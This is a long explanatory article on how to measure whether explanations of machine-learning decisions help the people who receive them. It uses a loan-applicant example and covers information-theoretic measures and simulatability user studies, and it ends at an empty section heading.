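# How to measure whether an explanation of a model's decision is useful to the people who receive it

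## What it means for an explanation to be useful to someone

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to account for a model's outputs in terms a person can follow. In this field, an explanation is anything a developer shows someone for that purpose, such as a sentence with some words highlighted, a few similar cases, or a paragraph of reasons. The person who receives it normally has a task to do with it, and the explanation is useful to the extent that it helps with that task. Researchers have mostly tested whether explanations match what happened inside the model, but even an explanation that matches perfectly may not help the person do the task better.

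*Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) describes an invented loan applicant, Judith, who earns a salary of $30,000 and asks for $5,600 over 60 months to start a business. Her credit rating is F, on a scale from A (best) to F (worst). Suppose a credit-scoring model recommends refusing her, the screen shows her rating as the reason, and a loan officer makes the final decision.

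The loan officer has to accept or overrule the recommendation, so she needs help judging whether this one output is right. The explanation "Credit rating F" gives her little, since the rating was already in the file. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), an IBM Research guide to explanation methods, suggests showing such an officer other applicants who resemble the current one. If the bank lent to several people much like Judith and most of them repaid, the officer has reason to doubt the refusal.

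Judith wants to know what would change the decision on her loan. *Directive Explanations* gives three possible replies. One is that she would have got the loan with a rating of C. Another adds that she could reach a C in six months by setting up automatic deductions from her savings account so that her credit card payments go out on time. The third also mentions six months of punctual payments but leaves her to work out how to manage them. All three rest on the same fact about the model, but they differ a good deal in what they help her do next.

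An auditor sees Judith as one case in a sample and wants to know how the model treats everybody else. He may ask whether it refuses every applicant with an F, whether a salary of $90,000 would have changed the decision for Judith, and whether age matters. He has to predict what the model will do in cases he hasn't seen, and one reason for one refusal gives him little to go on. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes local explanations, which cover a single decision, from global ones, which cover the patterns in a model's behaviour. A local explanation can be enough for Judith, but the auditor usually needs a global one.

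An explanation that is useful to one reader may be useless to another. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019) gives the example of a lender telling an applicant that "your profile was similar to that of person B, whom we also refused", which might help a developer check that the model works as intended but does very little for the applicant. Readers' interests can also conflict. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, notes that the bank that supplies the explanation and the customer who reads it may want different things from it. Regulators have tried to protect the customer by requiring accuracy. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2023) stated that a lender may not use a standard checklist of reasons if those reasons do not specifically and accurately identify why it refused the credit.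 But "your credit rating is F" may be specific and accurate and still not tell Judith how to get to a C.

### The main forms of explanation

Feature highlighting marks the parts of the input that most affected the output. LIME, a common method, makes many small changes to one input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP divides the output among the features using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each feature adds across every order in which the features could be added. For Judith, either method would produce something like a bar chart, with a long bar for her credit rating and shorter ones for her salary and the size of the loan.

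Explanations by example show the reader similar cases, usually from the model's training data. Counterfactual explanations are closely related and describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with a C you would have got the loan".

A written rationale is a reason in ordinary sentences. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer. Some developers now show this text to users as an explanation, and *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is about traces written for those users.

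Research and practice favour different forms of explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, and 70.6% reported using feature highlighting. Of the conference papers they counted, only 18% dealt with feature highlighting, while 31% dealt with explanations in terms of the concepts a model represents internally. The sample is small, but it fits the suspicion that people in practice choose what is easy to install. Among those surveyed, 52.9% gave ease of implementation or good documentation as a reason for their choice, while 29.4% cited rigorous research.

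### Faithful, plausible, useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Usefulness is a third property, because it also depends on the reader's task. An explanation can have some of these properties without the others.

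An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns to imitate reasons written by humans. Suppose a bank trains one on its old refusal letters. Loan officers often write "low credit rating", so the generator writes it too, even if the model turned Judith down because of her postcode. She spends six months repairing her rating and applies again, and the model refuses her again. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the prediction. They think this may be the worst case, worse than a reason that is obviously wrong.

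The opposite case, an explanation that is faithful but implausible, is less familiar and probably matters more for measurement. If the model had marked Judith down for applying late at night, a faithful explanation would look ridiculous, but it would be just what the auditor was looking for. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, collects several warnings that an explanation may look wrong either because it misdescribes the model or because the model itself is flawed, and that nobody can tell which by looking at the explanation. If people score explanations by how reasonable they seem, they will therefore give low scores to some of the most valuable ones.

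An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although none of them has anything to do with how the model reached its output. The highlights only signal whether the output is correct, and a plain confidence score could serve the same purpose without misleading users about the model's reasoning. A loan officer might be quite happy with this system, but an auditor would learn nothing from it about how the model treats people. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better performance by users is no evidence of faithfulness. This seems right, so no experiment on decisions can replace a check against the model itself.

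*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people benefit from explanations of models that sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. One was a simple linear model, which adds up a weight for each word. The highlights showed those weights, so they were about as faithful as highlights can be. In test rounds without highlights, people who had practised with them guessed the model's output correctly 54.5% of the time, and people who had never seen any did so 53.1% of the time, which is no real difference. But when asked to edit a review to lower the model's confidence, the highlight group reduced it by 8.9 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for the others. The same explanation gave some help with a question like Judith's (what would change this?) and no detectable help with the auditor's. The models were older and much smaller than today's,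 but the point that usefulness depends on the task applies whatever their size.

How readers feel about an explanation is another poor guide to how much it helps them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security. Some got informative explanations and others got empty ones that only looked like explanations. Both groups were equally satisfied, but those given informative explanations made smaller errors on a later test. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people each judge eight loan applications. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than feature-based ones, yet counterfactuals were associated with more accurate decisions. The accuracy result needs some caution because it comes from an analysis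 that Cau and Spano ran after their planned tests. In the planned comparison, no form of explanation improved accuracy by enough to pass the study's threshold.

An explanation may also persuade people to agree with the model more often, whether or not the model is right. This can be mistaken for usefulness when the model is right most of the time.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of explanations by how close they come to actual use, and researchers still use their scheme.

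The most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do their real task. For example, loan officers would decide actual applications with and without the explanation, and the researcher would compare the results. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a shortened version of the task if the experts have little time, and they recommend also measuring how much an explanation written by a human helps with the same task. Without that comparison, the researcher can't tell whether a small gain means the method failed or is all that any explanation could have achieved.

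Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task. Laypeople take the place of experts, which makes the study cheaper and the pool of participants larger. Doshi-Velez and Kim list three designs:

- In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one.
- In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct.
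- In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and they work out what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

These designs measure different things. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants made a forced choice in each of 32 lending scenarios, picking the feedback they thought would be more useful to the bank's customer. This is a sensible way to find out what onlookers believe would help the customer, but it doesn't measure whether the customer would act differently because of it. Only the simulation tasks have right answers to check participants' responses against.

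Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes some property of the explanation, such as how few features it mentions or how much deleting the highlighted words changes the output. This is fast, and it is the only acceptable option where a human trial would be unethical. But someone must first have shown that the property goes along with something people need, and often nobody has. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these scores fit best where human experiments have already validated the type of model. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared standard computed scores for Shapley-based explanations with 3,735 instances of people working with an AI system, and found that the scores were poor predictors of how clear people found the explanations or how confident they felt in their decisions.

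### How often researchers test with people

Researchers rarely test explanations of AI models on people, though estimates of how rarely vary. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested human involvement. The team read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the collection, had tested their method on people.

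The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", which is what most researchers call such a test. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would bring the share up to only 7%. Other counts are higher. Nauta and colleagues looked at 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in five had tested the method with users, and one in three offered only hand-picked examples. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model read 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. It found user studies in 11% and claimed tests of faithfulness in 56%, and the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. A fair estimate is probably between a tenth and a fifth for papers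 at the main conferences, with 0.7% as a floor for the literature at large. Papers at conferences on human-computer interaction, which Moshkovitz and colleagues left out, report user studies more often.

Existing tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many papers only asked participants whether the method was explainable, yes or no, or compared it with a plainly worse alternative. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 human studies, which had between 3 and 680 participants; 81 had fewer than 100. Small studies have trouble detecting modest effects, so a null result from one of them is weak evidence that there is no effect. Practitioners also seem to have trouble judging explanations. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% said that one difficulty was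 not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

### What one can measure

When researchers test explanations with people, they usually measure understanding, trust and performance, according to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025). Each of these terms covers several quantities that can move in different directions, and it helps to choose among them with a particular reader in mind. Performance, for instance, means little until someone has defined the decision. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it improves the expected result of a specified decision. For the loan officer, this would require specifying her options (lend or refuse), the fact she doesn't know (whether Judith will repay) and what each combination is worth to the bank.

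The table sets out the main quantities, with the readers from the loan case.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Recipient it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | By how many bits does the explanation reduce uncertainty about the model's output? | A developer who wants to screen explanations before anyone reads them |
| Conditional mutual information | How much of that reduction goes beyond what the reader already knew? | A loan officer who has the file in front of her |
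| Simulatability | How accurately can the reader predict the model's outputs? | The auditor |
| Counterfactual simulation | Can the reader predict the output after a change to an input whose output they have seen? | The applicant, and an auditor who looks for forbidden factors |
| Tested understanding | Can the reader answer questions about how the model works? | The auditor, and an applicant who wants to contest the refusal |
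| Felt understanding or satisfaction | Does the reader believe that the explanation helped? | A designer who wants people to keep reading the explanations |
| Calibrated trust | Does the reader's confidence in the model match how often it is right, case by case? | The loan officer |
| Sensitivity | How well does the reader tell the model's correct outputs from its wrong ones? | The loan officer |
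| Acceptance bias | How readily does the reader accept the model's outputs, right or wrong? | The loan officer's manager |
| Overreliance | How often does the reader follow the model when it is wrong? | The loan officer's manager, and the auditor |
| Value of explanation | How much does the explanation improve the expected quality of decisions, or how much could it? | The loan officer, and the bank that pays for the system |

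## Computing how much an explanation tells its reader about the model's output

An explanation helps someone predict a model's output only if it reduces their uncertainty about that output. Information theory measures this reduction in bits. The calculation needs the model's outputs, the explanations that went with them, and an assumption about what the reader already knows, so a developer can run it before recruiting any study participants.

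### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a quantity. Take a novice at the bank who knows only that the model refuses half of all applicants. If she gives an outcome probability p and it happens, her surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. That makes 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3.32 bits for one tenth, and nothing for a certainty. Entropy is the surprise she should expect on average:

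H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

Here Y is the model's output, and the sum runs over its possible values. For the novice, H(Y) is 1 bit, the maximum for an output with two possible values. If the model refused 90% of applicants, the entropy would be 0.47 bits, because she would expect a refusal and usually see one.

Now suppose the screen shows an explanation, E, that gives the applicant's debt as high or low. Half the applicants have high debt. The model refuses 90% of them, and it refuses 10% of those with low debt. Once the novice has read either version, her remaining entropy is 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the average reduction:

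I(E; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | E) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

The term H(Y | E) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows E.

A loan officer with the file open already knows the debt level. Her gain is the conditional mutual information, which counts only the reduction beyond her background knowledge, U:

I(E; Y | U) = H(Y | U) − H(Y | U, E)

Her entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after she reads the explanation, so it gives her 0 bits of information. An intermediate case is a trainee who might guess the debt level from the applicant's occupation and be right 80% of the time. When he guesses "high", he should put the chance of a refusal at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, which leaves him with 0.83 bits of entropy. The explanation reduces this to 0.47 bits, so it gives him 0.36 bits of information.

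Background knowledge can raise the value of an explanation as well as lower it. Suppose the explanation reads "same debt level as the previous applicant". It gives no information to someone who never saw the previous file, but it gives the full 0.53 bits to an officer who remembers that file and has not yet opened the new one.

### Putting the reader into the formula

Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, proposed using conditional mutual information to measure how much a particular person learns about a model's prediction from an explanation. They write it I(e; ŷ | u), where e is the explanation, ŷ the prediction and u a summary of the case as the reader understands it. The summary might be the prediction of a much simpler model built on the few features the reader expects to matter, or a single higher-level feature,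 such as the spacing of the eyes in a photograph of a face. The best explanation for this reader is the one in a permitted set that makes I(e; ŷ | u) largest. Someone has to choose that set, and a larger one allows more informative explanations but also some that are harder to follow or slower to compute.

Jung and Nardelli work out one case in full. They assume that the features follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution, that the prediction and the reader's summary are both weighted sums of the features, and that an explanation consists of showing the reader at most s features. For normal variables, entropy depends only on variance, so the measure becomes

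I(e; ŷ | u) = ½ log(variance of ŷ given u) − ½ log(variance of ŷ given u and e)

The choice of explanation does not affect the first term, so maximising the information means finding the s features that leave the least variance in the prediction once the reader's summary, u, is taken into account. This is a sparse regression problem, in which ŷ is predicted from u and the features, with at most s features getting a non-zero weight. An exact search is impractical with many features, so Jung and Nardelli suggest the Lasso, a standard method that penalises the total size of the weights and so pushes most of them to zero. It finds the right features if they are only weakly correlated with one another and with u.

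To see what the conditioning does, suppose a credit model's score is 3 × debt + 2 × income + 1 × loan size. The features are independent, each is scaled to a variance of 1, and each is signed so that a higher value means more risk. The score then has a variance of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The explanation may show only one feature.

| Feature shown | Bits for a novice | Bits for an officer who knows the debt |
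|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.74 | 0 |
| Income | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| Loan size | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Debt has the largest weight, so a method that ignores the reader would show it to everyone, including the officer, for whom it is the only feature not worth showing.

*Learning to Explain*, by Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), introduces the best-known method that does not account for the reader in this sense. The method maximises the unconditional I(X_S; Y), the mutual information between a chosen subset of the features and the model's output. Computing this directly is infeasible, so the method trains two neural networks together. The first selects a fixed number of features, and the second predicts the model's output from those features alone. No prediction can score better on average than the true probabilities, so the second network's score gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and training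 raises that bound.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on people. The model they explained classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the method picked ten words from each review, which averaged 231 words. Crowd workers who saw only the ten words matched the model's label 84.4% of the time over 500 reviews, though this figure appears to exclude reviews they judged neutral. The paper cites 83.3% for people who read the whole review, so the ten words kept most of what readers needed to judge the sentiment. It is much less clear that anyone learned about the model. The model was right about 90% of the time, so a person who judged every review correctly would match it about 90% of the time without knowing how it worked. The method is also open to label leakage, since a network that sees the whole input can learn to encode the prediction in its choice of features, as *Have We Learned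 to Explain?* (2021) warns.

Jung and Nardelli did not test any human readers. Their experiment used an aerial photograph of Helsinki, in which the model predicted the brightness of one pixel from its neighbours. They represented the user by the average brightness of those neighbours, assuming that someone with experience of images would think of it. The formula is sound, but the experiment can't show whether a variable like u can represent a loan officer's knowledge. In practice, she would have to do a lot of work before receiving any explanation, because she would need to supply her own summary for every case in the training sample.

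In later work with other colleagues, Jung changed the model instead of the explanation. *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, 2020) penalises the model during training for H(ŷ | u), the uncertainty that remains about its predictions for someone who knows u. One application is a hate-speech detector for a user who associates hate speech with certain keywords. The penalty pushes the detector towards predictions that this user could anticipate. A credit model that refused everybody would have zero entropy for every reader and count as perfectly explainable, so the method balances the penalty against the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a poor user signal can make the predictions less accurate.

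### Why an ideal reader gains nothing

The loan example has so far assumed that the reader sees the explanation before the output, but the two usually arrive together. Once the officer has read "refuse", the output is part of her background U, so H(Y | U) is zero and no explanation can reduce it further. The measure therefore needs a different target when the reader has already seen the output.

One option is to measure how much the explanation tells the reader about whether the output is correct. Suppose 70% of the model's refusals are correct, meaning the applicant would have defaulted. Debt is the stated reason for half of the refusals, and 90% of those are correct. The applicant's postcode is the stated reason for the other half, and 50% of those are correct. The officer's entropy about correctness is 0.88 bits before she reads the reason and averages 0.73 bits afterwards, so the reason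 gives her about 0.15 bits of information. Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined highlights, which signal only whether the model is right, would remove all of her uncertainty.

Another candidate is the model's behaviour on other inputs, which is what the auditor cares about. He knows that the model refused Judith, who has an F rating and earns $30,000. He thinks the model refuses either everyone with an F or everyone who earns less than $50,000, and he considers the two equally likely. The next applicant has an F and earns $90,000, so he puts the chance of a refusal at one half. A faithful explanation that names Judith's rating as the reason the model refused her gives him 0 bits about her output, which he had already seen, and 1 bit about the next applicant's.

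A change of target doesn't remove a deeper problem. Most explanation methods compute the explanation from the input and the output. Consider a reader who has both, knows how the model and the explanation method work, and can do any calculation instantly:

1. She can work out the explanation herself before anyone shows it to her.
2. When it appears, it therefore changes none of her probabilities, whether they concern the output, its correctness or the next applicant.
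3. With the same probabilities, she makes the same decisions.

Guo and colleagues prove a version of this result for decisions. An ideal agent that knows the exact joint probabilities of everything involved can expect to do equally well with or without the explanation. They add that if the agent has all of the model's inputs, the prediction is redundant too.

Explanations are therefore useful only because readers are limited. Some readers have only part of the input, such as an officer who sees a one-page summary when the model used five years of bank statements. Others have the whole input but can't do the calculation. The auditor doesn't know the model, which is why an explanation could give him one bit of information about the next applicant.

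*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes this last kind of limit precise with an example. An agent sees a number and has to predict something that depends on how far the number is from the average, but it doesn't know the average. Subtracting the average first improves the agent's prediction, even though the new number is a fixed function of the old one. Similarly, "debt $8,000 above average" may help a novice who can't interpret "debt $20,000".

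### Counting only what a reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) changes the definition of information to account for the reader's limited computing power. Its example is a set of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. By Shannon's definition, the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even though they carry almost none for anyone else.

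The new quantity, V-information, depends on a class of readers, V. Each reader in the class is a function f that takes in a signal and returns a probability for every possible output. The class has its own version of entropy, which is the lowest average surprise that any of its members can achieve:

Hᵥ(Y | E) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of log₂(1/f[E](Y))

Iᵥ(E → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | E)

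Hᵥ(Y) is the same minimum for readers who receive no signal. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information, but for smaller classes the two can differ a lot.

Suppose a credit model refuses an applicant if exactly one of two boxes on the form, "new job" and "new address", is ticked. Each box is ticked half the time, independently of the other. Readers who consider one box at a time learn nothing about the output, because the model refuses half the applicants whether or not a given box is ticked. The form has 1 bit of mutual information with the output but 0 bits of V-information for these readers. If they are also given the sentence "exactly one box is ticked" or "the boxes match", whichever is true, they gain the full bit. The sentence adds no Shannon information to the form, but it makes the form's information usable. Xu and colleagues describe this as creating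 usable information through computation, a fair description of what most explanations are supposed to do.

The choice of V is a hypothesis about the reader. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), which uses V-information to study the inner workings of language models, recommends choosing V on grounds outside the theory. For explanations, this would mean evidence about what loan officers can work out. The paper also extends the measure to count only what a signal adds to a baseline. One trains a predictor on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the signal together, then subtracts the first score from the second. This differs from comparing the signal's own score with the baseline's, because a note that covers only unusual applicants might predict the output badly by itself and still supply what the officer's rules of thumb leave out. *REV* (Chen, Brahman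 and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to written rationales, using a sentence that merely restates the input and the answer as the baseline.

The information can also be measured for each case. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines pointwise V-information as the surprise at the actual output without the signal minus the surprise with it. For the novice who reads "high debt", a refusal scores +0.85 bits. An approval scores −2.32 bits, because the explanation led her to expect a refusal. With nine refusals for every approval, the average is the same 0.53 bits as before.

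V-information can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that any reader in V be free to ignore the signal. People can't always ignore an explanation, and they may draw too strong a conclusion from it. The novice gains the 0.53 bits if she responds to "high debt" by putting the chance of a refusal at 90%. If she is so convinced that she puts it at 99.9%, and at 0.1% for low debt, she loses almost 9 bits on each of the rare exceptions and her average gain falls to 0.002 bits. If she were even slightly more confident, she would be worse off than before she read the explanation. The explanation is the same in both cases, so a calculation based on an ideal response wouldn't show whether it had informed her or made her overconfident.

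### From bits to accuracy

A bank manager would rather know how many more outputs the reader will predict correctly than how many bits the explanation conveys. Mutual information sets an upper limit on that increase. The derivation uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about how far apart two sets of probabilities can be, and measures information in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

1. Without the explanation, the reader's best guess is the most probable output. With it, her best guess is the output that is most probable given e. Her accuracy can't improve by more than the increase in the probability of that second output.
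2. This increase is no larger than the sum of the changes in all the probabilities, Σ |p(y | e) − p(y)|.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum is at most √(2D), where D = Σ p(y | e) ln(p(y | e)/p(y)). This D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the explanation moved the reader's probabilities.
4. The average of D over all explanations is the mutual information I. An average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so the average gain in accuracy is at most √(2I).

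The same steps work with the reader's background included, and then I is the conditional mutual information.

For the novice, I is 0.37 nats and √(2I) is 0.86, which limits her gain to 86 percentage points. This limit isn't useful, because she starts at 50% and can't gain more than 50 points. Step 2 can be tightened. Probabilities add up to one, so one of them can rise only if others fall by the same total, and the increase is at most half the sum of the absolute changes. This lowers the limit to √(I/2), or 43 points. Her actual gain is 40 points, from 50% to 90%.

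The limit doesn't guarantee any gain in accuracy, because an explanation can carry information without changing the reader's best guess. Suppose the model refuses 80% of applicants, and the explanation moves the reader's estimate of the chance of refusal to 95% in half the cases and 65% in the other half. The explanation carries 0.11 bits, so the limit would allow a gain of nearly 20 percentage points. But "refuse" remains the best guess every time, and accuracy stays at 80%. The sharper estimates might still help someone who had to set aside money against the loans. For reasoning traces, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that positive mutual information between a trace and an output is necessary, but not sufficient, for the trace to help anyone identify a property of that output.

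The limit is correct only if U contains what the reader has taken in, rather than everything she has been given, because it assumes that she makes the best possible use of what she has, both before and after the explanation. In the example with the two boxes, the sentence carries 0 bits beyond the form, yet readers who look at one box at a time go from 50% to 100%. If U contains the whole form, the limit wrongly implies that the sentence can't help these readers.

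### Estimating the quantity in practice

With two debt levels and two outputs, a researcher can estimate mutual information by counting cases, but counting fails when explanations are free text. If 1,000 written reasons are all different, each occurs with exactly one output. Every reason then appears to determine the output perfectly, and the estimate reaches its maximum even if the reasons are random strings of letters. Guo and colleagues run into the same problem with medical images and text, where a naive estimate can show a spuriously perfect result. To address it, they sort the signals into a limited number of groups, estimate the probabilities from one part of the data and test them on another. The grouping discards detail, so the result may miss information a person would notice.

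Another way to keep the problem manageable is to reduce the explanation to a few numbers. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions when given a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. One passage, for instance, places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. The target is whether the model answered from the passage or from memory, and the signal is the highest importance scores that a highlighting method assigns within the passage. Sun and colleagues divide the mutual information by H(Y) to get the share of the uncertainty that the highlights remove, which would be 53% for the novice at the bank. This makes results comparable between models that rely on the passage to different degrees. But the calculation uses the scores,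 whereas a person sees the highlighted words and knows what they mean.

The more general approach is to train a predictor to guess the output from the explanation and measure its average surprise on cases it hasn't seen. Subtracting this average from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error, but a weak predictor makes the bound too low. V-information partly avoids this problem because its definition includes the class of predictors. Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee on the error of the estimate, with one term that grows with the complexity of the class and another that shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The guarantee is cautious. With 10,000 cases and predictors that never give any output a probability below 10%, the second term alone allows an error of about 0.18 bits at 95% confidence, a third of the information the debt explanation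 provides.

For a yes-or-no output, the mutual information is at most 1 bit. If the output is a long text, such as a legal memo or a page of code, it can run to hundreds of bits, but the number of samples limits how large a value can be certified. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that if a method produces a lower bound from N samples and is right 99% of the time whatever the underlying distribution, the bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. This is 34 bits with 10,000 samples and 47 bits with a million. Certifying 300 bits would take around 10⁴⁴ samples.

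If N texts contain no repeats, they may come from an unlimited supply, but they could also come from a pool of roughly N² texts, since N texts drawn from such a pool would probably contain no repeats either. A pool of N² texts has an entropy of at most 2 ln N nats, and mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a cautious method can't guarantee more than that. Estimators in common use have related limits. Xu and colleagues point out that one of them, contrastive predictive coding, can't return more than the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at a time. With 1,024 examples, its maximum is 10 bits, however much information there is.

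McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee of a lower bound. This means training one model to predict the output text without the explanation and another to predict it with the explanation, then taking the difference between their average surprises. Each average overestimates the corresponding entropy, so the difference may be too high or too low, but in their experiments it gave realistic values, while lower bounds did worse. Language models make this easy because they already assign a probability to every word of a text. The difference is then best interpreted as V-information for language models of that kind, and a loan officer may learn much more or less from the same explanation.

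## Testing whether people can predict the model after reading its explanations

The most direct way to measure simulatability is to have people predict the model's outputs with and without explanations. The difference in their accuracy estimates how much the explanations contributed. Because the test uses real readers, it avoids the assumptions about readers' knowledge and limits that the calculations in bits require. However, people can often score well without having learned anything about the model.

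### The procedure

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a four-phase test that later studies have both borrowed from and criticised. For an auditor at the bank, it would go like this:

1. In the learning phase, he studies 16 past applications and sees the model's decision on each, without explanations.
2. In the baseline phase, he puts those applications away and predicts the model's decisions on 32 new ones.
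3. In the explanation phase, he goes back to the first 16, and each decision now comes with an explanation.
4. In the second prediction phase, he predicts 32 decisions again, with no explanations in view.

If he gets 20 of the 32 right at first and 24 afterwards, his accuracy rises from 62.5% to 75%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points.

Hase and Bansal used the same cases in both prediction phases. This keeps the difficulty constant, but participants may remember their first answers or change them on reflection. Alternatively, researchers can prepare two sets of cases of similar difficulty. Half the participants start with one set and half with the other, so any remaining difference between the sets cancels out.

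The test above is forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, the auditor sees an application, the model's decision on it and an altered version of the application. He predicts the model's decision on the altered version, once without an explanation of the original decision and once with it. For example, he might know that the model refused Judith and have to predict what it would have done if she had earned $90,000. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted participants to find for themselves a change that would alter the decision. Hase and Bansal supplied the change because that makes it easier to collect many predictions, and recent work such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the task as they did.

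### Design choices that decide the result

People can match an accurate model's outputs just by judging the cases well themselves, as with the ten-word film reviews. Hase and Bansal prevented this by showing equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs of each kind. In the loan case, this would mean equal numbers of good approvals, bad approvals, good refusals and bad refusals, so an auditor who always gave the correct answer would score 50%. This balancing makes the model look far worse than it is, so participants need to know about it. A researcher can also choose a task that people do poorly. Arora and colleagues used fake hotel reviews, which people identify with only about 60% accuracy.

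The researcher also has to decide whether explanations stay on the screen while people predict. If people can see the explanation of a case while predicting the model's output for it, the explanation may reveal that output, a problem called label leakage. LIME's usual display, for example, includes the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had explained the same cases they asked people to predict. Hiding the explanations solves this, but the test then partly measures memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported trouble retaining what they had learned. Arora and colleagues therefore gave people a test case after every two training cases.

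Their results show how much can depend on whether people see explanations during the test. People who could see highlights from the linear model reversed its output on 36.7% of the reviews they edited, compared with 8.2% for people without highlights. On later reviews, where nobody saw highlights, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%, so the people who had seen highlights kept almost none of their advantage. The first comparison may be the relevant one for a reader who will always have explanations, but an auditor who wants to know how the model behaves in general needs the second.

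Practice can also improve participants' predictions. In Hase and Bansal's study, participants had studied the 16 learning cases a second time and were making a second attempt at the same predictions, so the claim that any improvement between the two prediction phases must come from the explanations is too strong. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) criticise the fixed order for this reason in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. A control group that goes through all four phases without seeing any explanations would separate the two effects. If accuracy rises from 60% to 72% with explanations and from 60% to 67% without them, the explanations account for 5 of the 12 percentage points.

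The results of a counterfactual test depend on which changes the researcher makes. If most changes leave the model's output the same, people can score well by repeating the original answer, so Hase and Bansal arranged for half of their changes to alter the output. Their automatic method of changing texts also produced some odd sentences, such as "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two" from "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". The model still has to classify such sentences, even though readers are unlikely to see them in practice.

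A change can also fall outside what the explanation covers. One explanation in their study gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive output, and the changed text replaced that word with "teary". The condition no longer applied, so readers could not use the explanation to predict the new output. A researcher who used only changes that the explanation covers would make the explanation look better than it is, while one who chose changes at random might find no effect even for a good explanation. It seems best to choose changes to suit the reader, so Judith's test should use changes she could make, and the auditor's should include changes to age and postcode.

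The test also needs a rule for cases where participants have no idea what the model will do. If they can skip those cases, an explanation that covers only a few cases very well gets a high score. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time, which avoids this problem but adds a good deal of random guessing.

### What the tests have found for classifiers

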